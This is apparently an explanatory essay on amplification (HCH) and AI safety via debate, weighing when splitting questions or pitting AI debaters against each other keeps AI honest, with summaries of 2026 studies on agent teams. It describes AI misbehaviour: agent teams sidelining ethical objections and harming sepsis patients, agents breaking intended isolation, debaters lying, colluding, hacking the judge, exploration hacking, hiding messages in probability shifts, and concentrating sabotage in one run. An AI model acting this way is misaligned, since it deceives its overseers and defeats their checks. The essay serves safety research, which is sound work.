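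Wei Dai doubted that we can learn much about HCH from the failures of real organisations. Economists explain many of those failures by conflicting interests, and copies of one person have no such conflicts. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought that a society of his own copies might avoid being taken over by persuasive messages, because the copies would be watching for them. He wasn't confident of this, and he was much more pessimistic about copies of most other people.

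### Two innocent questions

Christiano's other route to an incorrigible group needs only two questions. Suppose a worker who wants to help a user asks a second worker, "What does the user want?" and gets an honest description of the user's values. The first worker then asks a third, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" and again gets an honest answer. A well-meaning person might take either step, but together the workers are searching for whatever behaviour scores best against a written description of the user's values.

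A student might ask such a system for help planning her week. One worker reports that she wants to finish her thesis by Friday. A second worker, who sees only this description and a list of possible actions, looks for the actions that make finishing by Friday most likely. Hiding her friends' messages from her and not mentioning that her department grants extensions would both score well. A corrigible assistant would have told her about the extensions and asked what she preferred. No worker has lied or disobeyed an instruction, but the system as a whole is deceiving her. If the description leaves out that she wants to be able to change the plan, the second worker also has no reason to choose actions that let her change it.

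A thoughtful person who saw the whole exchange would probably notice the problem. Splitting the work more finely makes workers less likely to notice it, since each might only compare two scores. An opponent might point it out, but amplification doesn't include one.

Christiano thought that avoiding this failure would take more than sensible workers. The person directing the tree would also have to know which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible and avoid introducing them. This is much more than the locality argument seems to require at first. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably manage it today, but he expected it to go well mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory.

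The same danger can appear when a tree is used to make up for a missing talent. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano noted that people sometimes solve problems with a flash of insight that they cannot break into steps. A tree could instead generate a vast number of candidate solutions and check each one. With enough candidates, the checkers may accept one that fools them instead of one that works. Christiano proposed making the checking process much larger than the search to defend against this. He said the real question was whether such a process can be made secure.

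### Teams of AI agents

Recent experiments with teams of AI agents offer some evidence about what happens when individually trained models combine their work. An agent in these teams typically keeps working throughout a project, exchanges messages with other agents and acts on shared files or other resources. A worker in an amplification tree, by contrast, receives a question, returns an answer to whoever asked, and has no other effect. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning, explains that this restriction makes each worker's duty easy to state. If workers cannot alter data that others depend on, each one's duty is to return whatever most helps the worker who asked.

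In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 12 tasks, once as a single agent and once as a team. In ten of them, it wrote a consulting proposal for a client whose business goals created an incentive for misconduct. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. A real lender had pursued that goal through discriminatory lending and paid more than $300 million in a settlement. A grading model scored the proposals from 1 to 7 on how well they followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

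Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points lower than single agents. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two reasons, and both resemble the arguments about trees. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed without considering them. Second, when agents objected, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal drew mainly on agents who had gone along with the request. This is a kind of selection, although it favoured willing colleagues rather than persuasive arguments, as in Wentworth's example.

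The effect depends on the model and the task. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost closed in the consulting work and in one of two programming tasks, but stayed the same size in the other. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the two OpenAI models they tested.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up the two programming tasks with five Claude models. In each team, a manager divided the project into eight parts, and eight coders built one part each. The coders could not message one another, but they shared a folder of files. In one task they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000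 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445.

The measure of safety was therefore how many cases the program caught when the builders had to compromise. When a team of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model in the study, built the program, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when a single Mythos Preview agent built it. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other task, building a news recommender without filling it with misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model that behaves well alone, or in a team on one task, may not behave well in a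 team on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents beat teams by 24 points. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that labelled the sepsis transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, though it had to support each one with a quotation.

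Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the finished program and put one coder in charge of meeting those requirements, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of all five models back to the level of single agents. On the recommender task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

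This remedy is hard to reconcile with the locality argument, because it gives one worker a view of the whole product and the power to change any part of it, while a tight limit on input is meant to ensure that no worker sees that much. A tree could include a safety lead if its workers can read a lot, but workers who see only a few words at a time would have to split up even the question of whether the whole product is safe, and none of them could see the whole product.

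The team failures in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) are less closely related, because each agent worked for a different user. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in which users competed for a computing budget, appointments at a clinic, a group order or booking, or a place in a queue for merging code. *Worse Together* compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

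The clinic comes closest to a tree, because in half of its scenarios the facts showing that a patient's case was urgent arrived over several calls. The agents had to find the patient a slot in a full calendar and rebook whoever lost theirs. In those scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. Scattered information was only part of the problem. In 80% of the cases the Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. These agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5. In only 47% of its missed cases, a single agent had all the facts at some point.

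Explicit instructions fixed most of this. When the experimenters told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on facts that came from other callers and book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's success rate without those instructions was 84.3%. The improvement supports Saunders's idea that workers need a good manual, at least when whoever writes it already knows what tends to go wrong.

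In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of the completed team runs, but it entered that agent's working context in time in only 47–67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes that Opus 5 teams had failed, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. The teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order made almost no difference. The researchers found no single remedy that worked in every setting. Most of their results concern how well a group serves its users, not whether it pursues a harmful plan.

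Amplification trees avoid some of these problems by letting workers interact only through questions and answers, but this works only if the separation holds in practice. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate.

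## Why would an opponent keep an AI honest?

The locality argument relies on limits that keep each worker harmless. Debaters have no such limits and may plan a whole case in advance. In debate, only the judge needs protection, and the opponent is supposed to provide it.

The adversarial argument needs six premises:

1. The judge can correctly settle the last, smallest dispute in a debate.
2. A false claim is harder to defend than to refute.
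3. The debaters are about equally strong.
4. Their interests stay opposed.
5. Training brings their play close enough to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone.
6. Honest answers are enough for safety.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win. An equally strong opponent will find it and use it, because the game rewards doing so. A competent judge then decides for the right side, and with enough training, lying stops being a winning strategy, even if neither debater means well.

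### How one false step loses a debate

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice claims 170. In a debate that Irving and colleagues describe, she must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 170. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and whether that last number is prime. A debate over the number of primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds.

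Alice can't hide the error by moving it, because however she splits a false total, at least one part will be false. If she had told the truth, she would have had a true figure for any range Bob challenged. Because Alice has to defend every part of her claim, Bob can win the whole debate by refuting just one.

Human judges may find it strange that a debater can win by showing that one of an opponent's arguments is misleading and ignoring the rest. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Under this rule, if Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, Bob should lose. Irving and colleagues suspected that a judge would be tempted to go on believing the moving point.

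The rule also works poorly for conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. For these, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. They wanted experiments before anyone relied on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

Someone also has to choose which point to examine. If two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a judge who knows no physics can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI by having people play the debaters, described a solution on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021. Either debater may choose the next point of dispute by giving up a small part of its score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains what it gave up by reaching it, while a dishonest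 debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points.

In theory, these methods let a weak judge decide very hard questions. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one such problem. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. Real debaters may face an argument whose flaw neither of them can find in the time available.

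The length of a debate matters too. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which debaters can only reveal individual facts that the judge can check. They proved that the best play leads to the true answer if each debater can reveal as many facts as the question depends on, but this is not guaranteed with fewer. For example, the question might be whether an odd or even number of ten lamps are lit, when each lamp is equally likely to be on or off. A debater who can reveal only nine lamps tells the judge nothing about the answer, because it still depends on the tenth, and an opponent can stall by talking about something else. The prime-counting debate avoids this problem by letting debaters state totals, which they then have to defend.

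### What the judge has to be able to do

Even a small dispute may be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and definition, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may not know what its terms mean, but can still check whether the conclusion follows from statements that both debaters accept. Alice can't keep rejecting earlier statements, because she has already placed the first mistake in Lemma 23.8. Experiments are needed to test whether people can do this reliably, without letting a hidden flaw through.

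People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A debate follows a single line of argument, so Bob may have no chance to establish those facts.

Irving and colleagues suggested having several judges vote, giving more weight to the better ones, teaching people to judge, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Voting won't correct a false belief that most of the judges share. Better instructions may help, since Irving and colleagues cite research in which people scored higher on science tests when asked what is known instead of what they believe. The debaters would probably also learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps honesty only if the bias is easier to reduce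 than to strengthen.

A few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters don't know the judge's standards and see only the verdicts. In ordinary online learning, a model that sees the correct answers, with occasional errors among them, can end up wrong about as often as those answers are. In debate, the model never sees the correct answers, and if a problem takes d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. The paper proves this worst case with specially constructed problems, so the result doesn't show how much damage a typical judge's errors would do.

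A capable debater might also try to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues doubted that one short sentence could do this. They proposed keeping statements so short that an attack would need many of them, giving the opponent time to expose it. In amplification, locality limits what workers read for much the same reason, but in debate the limit applies only to what the judge reads.

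### Training an AI to convince people

"AI Safety via Debate" considers the objection that rewarding debaters for convincing the judge trains them to deceive. Part of its answer is that neither debater has to lie. Unlike a school debating team, which may have to defend a side it thinks is false, each AI debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. If both recommend Alaska for a vacation, they compete to give the judge the most useful true information about it. A debater can still lie, but lying is a poor strategy if the opponent can expose it.

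Without an effective opponent, a judge can end up approving many wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that self-play against an AI judge on school mathematics problems raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. Adding a critic doesn't always solve this, because critics can exploit a judge too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the critic in early trials won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured, until they limited its word count.

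Barnes told Filan that the danger was real, but that the low quality of political debate was weak evidence for it, because people have rarely tried hard to design debates that favour the truth. She suggested monitors who watch for suspicious tactics, bans on some kinds of rhetoric, and training that stops short of finding the most persuasive argument possible, though she still wasn't confident that everything would be fine.

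### Keeping the debaters opposed and evenly matched

Rewarding both debaters when both are honest would not reliably discourage deception, because developers have no independent measure of honesty and would end up rewarding pairs that seem honest. Two debaters could seem honest by telling the same lie, and neither would gain by exposing it.

Smaller changes to the rules can have a similar effect. Suppose Bob notices a subtle flaw in Alice's case. If he says nothing, he has a 50% chance of winning. If he points it out, he wins 45% of the time, loses 25% of the time, and leaves the judge confused the other 30%. If a coin toss settles confused debates, speaking up raises Bob's chance of winning to 60%. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, his chance is only 45%, so he does better by keeping quiet.

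Lechner and colleagues nevertheless recommend more research on cooperating debaters. They constructed a problem in which opposed debaters can keep giving wrong answers half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the correct answer. Debate is meant for systems that developers can't trust to have that goal, so the result is better evidence that opposition can lead to more wrong answers than that developers can safely remove it.

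A zero-sum score doesn't guarantee opposed interests. Irving and colleagues pointed out that one debater, Alice, might hack the computer running the debate so that both she and her opponent, Bob, win forever. Bob could win the current debate by reporting her attempt, but he might gain more by going along with it.

Bob must also be able to catch Alice for opposition to help. Using one model for both sides makes them equally able but gives them the same blind spots. The order of speaking may still favour one side. Developers can measure this advantage and correct it by running each debate once in each order, or by compensating the disadvantaged side, as Go does by giving 6.5 points to the player who moves second. Irving and colleagues also proposed letting each debater read the other's internal computations. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though Bob would still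 have to convince the judge.

### Can training find honest play?

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training has to find it and keep to it. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could prevent this. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, they get no more practice at exposing lies and forget how. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Developers can make this less likely by having the model also play against its earlier versions, as the first AlphaGo did in training, but this isn't guaranteed to work.

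A badly chosen training goal can make a critic useless even if the critic forgets nothing. In an example from Lechner and colleagues, Alice chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments. With the strong argument, the judge always reaches the correct answer. With the weak one, the verdict depends entirely on Bob's reply. Suppose Bob is trained to minimize his worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice is right and has the strong argument, so he loses whatever he does. All his strategies therefore count as equally good, including always agreeing with her. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. Bob agrees, so she wins and has no reason to change.

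The remedy is to count only the losses that Bob could have avoided. He then does best by challenging Alice every time, and she gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before she settles on the right one.

Good incentives may not be enough to keep an AI honest. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models under rules designed to favour honesty, and the models settled into uninformative play or exploited their opponents' weaknesses.

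No practical training will reach an exact equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, and they admitted that this was far from a solid argument. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble on a misleading claim, as a losing Go player may start a risky fight.

How well the debaters play also affects how much anyone can learn from a single debate. As Barnes explained to Filan, a transcript supports the winner's answer only if the reader can assume the loser would have challenged any other false claim.

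### Are honest answers enough?

Barnes told Filan that if people can get a model to tell them everything it knows, they can ask whether it is deceiving them, or whether its plan would give it power they would object to. They can then train it not to do these things. She also saw a gap in this approach. Some of what a model knows is rules of thumb that worked well in training, and a debater can't justify those without going back through the training data.

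*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* identifies another gap, using the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The verdict is right and the evidence is accurate, but the debater has also influenced what the judge believes about the cause, which nobody asked about.

In a mathematical version, the debater reports a series of probabilities and shifts each one slightly to convey a hidden message. Small enough shifts barely change its chance of winning, but the information they carry builds up over the rounds. An opponent who can challenge only one report at a time can't stop this, but one who can challenge the average shift over many rounds can catch smaller shifts. Averaging over four times as many rounds halves the smallest detectable shift. With this check, a debater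 who defends a true claim without shifting its reports still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1%. However, the check gives the judge more work and covers only this way of sending a message.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on the adversarial argument. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Irving and his three co-authors concluded that the sketch's argument "is not strong with current techniques". The sketch is mainly useful for identifying what is missing.

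In their example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Each run might last 12 hours and replace one or two weeks of human labour. At the end, the agent sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The questions they give it exclude value judgements. The safety case makes four claims:

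1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company is using the agent.
4. The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process in which judges examine every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would have to show that this process reaches the truth, that debate reaches almost the same answers, and that small differences in probability along the way don't change the outcome. The judges must also be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but Lechner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this.

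The first claim has a major gap. A model might deliberately avoid trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a counterargument it wants to keep from people. Training could then appear to have finished even though better play exists. One possible test is to stop training Alice and continue training Bob. If Bob finds no new way to beat her, this is some evidence that she hadn't been avoiding better play. But Bob may be a copy of the same model with the same reason to hold back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking.

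A model might also behave well only during training. In the sketch, debate and training therefore continue while the agent is in use, so that the same incentives apply. Before anyone uses a finished paper, another version of the model checks it in several debates, and the paper has to pass all of them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from the practice of safety-critical industries. It argues that these cases often justify a system after it has been developed, and focus too little on reducing hazards throughout its life. Continued training answers only part of this criticism, because it begins with a system the developer has already decided to use.

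The fourth claim depends on sabotage requiring many bad actions. Even then, a low average rate of bad actions doesn't rule out sabotage, because they could be concentrated in one run. Suppose that successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions, and that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, of which an average of 0.2%, or two, are bad. Over 20 runs, the agent could behave perfectly in 19 and take all 40 bad actions in the other one. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop runs from coordinating, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. If a single action could cause unacceptable harm, the argument fails altogether, because retraining would come too late.

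## Who has to find the right way to break up a question?

Amplification and debate both depend on breaking a hard question into pieces that a person can judge. In amplification, a person has to think of the pieces. In debate, the AI systems propose them, and the person only has to check the ones in dispute.

### Finding a tree and checking one

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expressed this difference as two hypotheses in a comment on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can do hard thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks. The strong hypothesis is that, for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into a correct answer. The weak hypothesis is that every correct answer has a supporting tree of subquestions, though the person need not be able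 to find it. Under this hypothesis, the person can check the answers at the bottom of the tree directly, can check each higher answer if the answers below it are correct, and never approves a wrong answer based on correct subanswers.

HCH and amplification need the strong hypothesis because their answers come from people splitting up questions. Debate needs only the weak hypothesis, which requires less of people, but the AI debaters must then be capable of finding the whole tree of subquestions.

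Harth gave an example of a proof that a newcomer could check but probably not find. He took a textbook exercise about seven-dimensional spaces and split its proof into seven claims. One was that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, which takes only school algebra to confirm. If the debaters disagree only about that claim, the judge doesn't need to know anything beyond that algebra. For two of the other claims, someone would first have to explain specialist terms to the judge.

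An honest debater who has such a tree can use the strategy from the prime-counting debate, stating subanswers and letting the opponent dispute one at each level. Demski objected that Bob might refuse to dispute any step. If Alice proves that 2 + 2 = 4, Bob could offer a rival derivation that it is 5, challenge her to find his mistake, and keep extending his argument so it never reaches the bottom. The strategy therefore needs a rule that makes debaters attack specific steps. It also needs a tree shallow enough for the debate to reach the bottom, and Shah thought that presumably not every question has one within a fixed depth.

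A person who can check trees might find one by trying every possibility, which would make the two hypotheses equivalent. For example, if someone suggests multiplying 83 by 97, a person can do the multiplication and see that 8,051 is not prime. Without that hint, the person can try dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn, and will reach 83 on the 23rd try. But for a number hundreds of digits long, people could still check a multiplication, while no feasible tree of workers could try every divisor.

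Harth had a similar reason for doubting that HCH would be superintelligent. He described thinking as constantly alternating between asking questions and answering them, with each answer suggesting a better question. Someone who thinks for a century can go back and forth millions of times, but a worker with an hour can do so only a few times. The worker can ask others what to ask next, but Harth suspected that finding the next subquestion takes most of the effort. He gave an 85% probability that Ought would fail to demonstrate that people with at most 30 minutes each could solve the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook.

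Harth ruled out an HCH that tries every possible split, because no trained model could imitate it. Shah wasn't convinced. If every worker asks two others, a tree 99 levels deep contains about 10^30 workers, and perfect distillation would reach that depth in only 99 rounds. He thought something closer to brute force was feasible at that size, though he didn't expect a small group of people to solve the textbook exercise either. Their core disagreement is whether a model can compress such a search.

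The formal version of debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition to the weak hypothesis. Alice proposes the subclaims, and people only need to confirm that correct subanswers would settle the main claim. Bob can then dispute a subclaim, or win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, she would have to be wrong about 17 of them for the conclusion to change. If she says that 50 do, a single mistake would change it, so Bob can object. This version of debate therefore can't settle a question whose only supporting arguments are fragile, even if every step in them is correct.

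### Two definitions of PSPACE

Irving and colleagues compared the schemes using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this program can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes answers for the program to check, it can also solve the problems in NP, whose answers are quick to check. For example, finding a delivery route under 500 kilometres may be hard, but adding up the distances on a proposed route is easy.

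Each further turn of argument takes the program one level higher. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, the program reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

PSPACE also has two definitions that match the two schemes. One is the set of problems that come down to who wins a game of polynomial length, as in debate. The other is the set of problems a computer can solve by recursion of polynomial depth, where it solves each problem by solving smaller ones, as in amplification. A limited memory is enough because the computer can explore one branch at a time and reuse the space. A tree that splits in two at each of 50 levels has about 10^15 branches, but the computer only has to store the 50 choices that led to its current position.

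A tree of workers can work out who wins a game by checking whether each possible move leads to a win. Conversely, a debate can determine what a tree would answer by following a single disputed branch to the bottom.

In theory, the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. With about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means, and three more for that step's two inputs and its result. The paper proves that for any problem such debates can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find the wrong step.

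HCH and debate are equivalent in power only if the depth of HCH's tree is limited. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) put the ordinary form of HCH in the same class as debate, PSPACE. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, showed that it reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. In the new proof, a worker who has to say what a computation looks like after a million steps asks others what it looked like one step earlier, and so on back to the start. An enormous step number takes few digits to write, so the tree can be exponentially deep. If workers can also pass along references to texts too long for them to read, HCH reaches every problem that a computer can solve at all.

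These results all assume optimal models and a human who can reliably solve anything in P. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* noted that he could solve small instances of logic puzzles that are very hard for computers in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, whereas people run out of time and attention. The classes are therefore better evidence of how much a scheme could extend a judge's abilities than of whether it would be safe.

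Debate also has trouble with chance events. Suppose Alice has to predict 100 coin tosses and claims they would all be heads. Any single toss that Bob disputes looks plausible, although the odds against the whole series are about 10^30 to one. Bob could expose this claim by counting the heads, but Irving and colleagues doubted that there is always such a clear sign of cheating. A worker in an amplification tree has no stake in the result and could presumably toss the coin.

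### Three parts in each scheme

Irving and colleagues also matched the schemes part by part. They divided amplification into an answerer, a questioner and a checker:

| Task | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | The answerer learns from answers that a person puts together with the model's help | One debater learns to win |
| Choose what to examine | The questioner learns to copy the subquestions people ask | The other debater learns to win by exposing flaws |
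| Reach a conclusion | The checker learns to copy how people combine subanswers | A human, or a model that predicts human verdicts, picks the winner |

Amplification has one powerful system and two stand-ins for people, while debate has two powerful systems and a single human or stand-in. Irving and colleagues called the equivalence between the two methods "far from exact". Debate gives feedback on the whole game and uses reinforcement learning. Amplification gives feedback on each step, and its simplest forms learn by copying examples. Developers can adjust these features in either direction, for instance by training debaters partly on statements that people wrote.

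The choice of subquestions matters more. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, while amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when people both ask the questions and judge the answers. If only a superhumanly clever question would reveal an answer's flaw, the questioners in an amplification tree might not think to ask it, unless developers train the questioner as an adversary. A strong debater might ask it. Debaters can pick one decisive point out of many, which also explains why the debate over 64 cities was so much shallower than the tree.

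### Can debate do without decomposition?

The PSPACE argument assumes that the judge is limited but makes no errors. Demski was more concerned that people are easy to manipulate. He imagined someone who approves an AI system's travel route whenever the proposal contains a word such as "peaceful", without checking the distances.

Demski's defence of debate assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. It doesn't assume that people can check a tree. A bad defeater is also a bad argument, so it has a defeater of its own. Demski based this on Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome violates people's values, someone could explain to them how. Demski considered the hypothesis neither clearly true nor clearly false, but found it hard to imagine a bad argument whose flaw no one could describe.

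In Demski's game, the judge scores each statement as it is made, assuming that nobody will defeat it. A debater who appears to defeat the previous statement gains one point, and the opponent loses two. A debater loses no points for conceding, and the debate may end at random after any turn. In his example, someone has found $100. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob replies that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and should buy doughnuts for colleagues instead. Alice answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts, and Bob concedes.

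The two-point penalty is meant to discourage lying. Suppose a debate has a 10% chance of ending before the opponent can answer a lie, and the opponent otherwise exposes it. With a one-point penalty, a lie would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so a losing debater would keep lying in the hope of having the last word. The two-point penalty makes the same lie lose 0.8 points on average.

Demski claimed only that his game could handle problems like those in NP. The judge evaluates the winning answer on its merits, and the later turns are meant to catch dishonesty, so they don't extend what the judge can check.

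Shah thought Demski's scoring rule made matters worse. If Alice opens with a lie, Bob gains one point by exposing it but loses two if she replies with another convincing lie, so he should speak up only if the chance of such a reply is below 50%. Otherwise he should concede, and Alice's lie stands. If every argument, honest or not, has a reply that would convince the judge, then no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski admitted that his rule helps only under strange assumptions that make debate look doomed anyway.

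Shah also argued that Demski had not avoided decomposition, since a chain of defeaters is itself a tree. The judge accepts an answer because its best defeater has a defeater, and so on. Shah reasoned that this tree satisfies the weak hypothesis if the judge can trust the debaters to have found the best defeaters.

Demski replied with a counterexample. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is the correct answer, but no argument of any length could establish it. Even if every bad argument has a defeater, some correct answers may have no good argument for them. Shah conceded that Demski's assumption did not seem to imply the weak hypothesis. He had been counting an answer as honest only if arguments without defeaters could eventually justify it.

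Debate might still protect people from manipulation on questions that nobody can break up, though it would answer fewer questions. But Demski thought a clever enough opponent might find a convincing reply to anything, even a good argument. His remaining hope was that such replies to honest arguments are harder to find during training than honest replies to lies. Shah agreed that one could make that argument, and Demski said that spelling it out had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

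### What very small pieces cost

People have some skills that they can't break into steps. Christiano discussed Dai's case of a person who has learned from many examples to translate French into English. She can't inspect what she has learned and can use it only by reading a sentence and translating it. If a tree splits the sentence so finely that no worker sees all of it, the translation gets worse.

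"Il a posé un lapin à son avocat" means "He stood up his lawyer", but a worker who sees one word at a time might translate it as "He put a rabbit to his avocado". Christiano expected that after enough rounds of amplification, the system might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

Christiano proposed to go on breaking tasks down anyway. In effect, this replaces the human overseer with one who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He thought this might be acceptable if enough copies of that overseer could still reason their way to arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. The system could then make up for its lost skills by learning to use outside sources, including human experts. But it would have to weigh each source's benefit against its risk, since outside material could contain the kind of attack that working in small pieces is meant to keep out.

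In debate, Alice can translate the whole sentence using any skill she has. But if Bob disputes the translation, she has to defend it to a judge who may know no French. She can easily defend her translation of an idiom, because a dictionary lists it. If her choice of words rests on a feel for tone that she acquired from millions of sentences, there may be no tree of reasons for the judge to check, in which case even the weak hypothesis fails.

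## What happens when the opponent cannot find the flaw?

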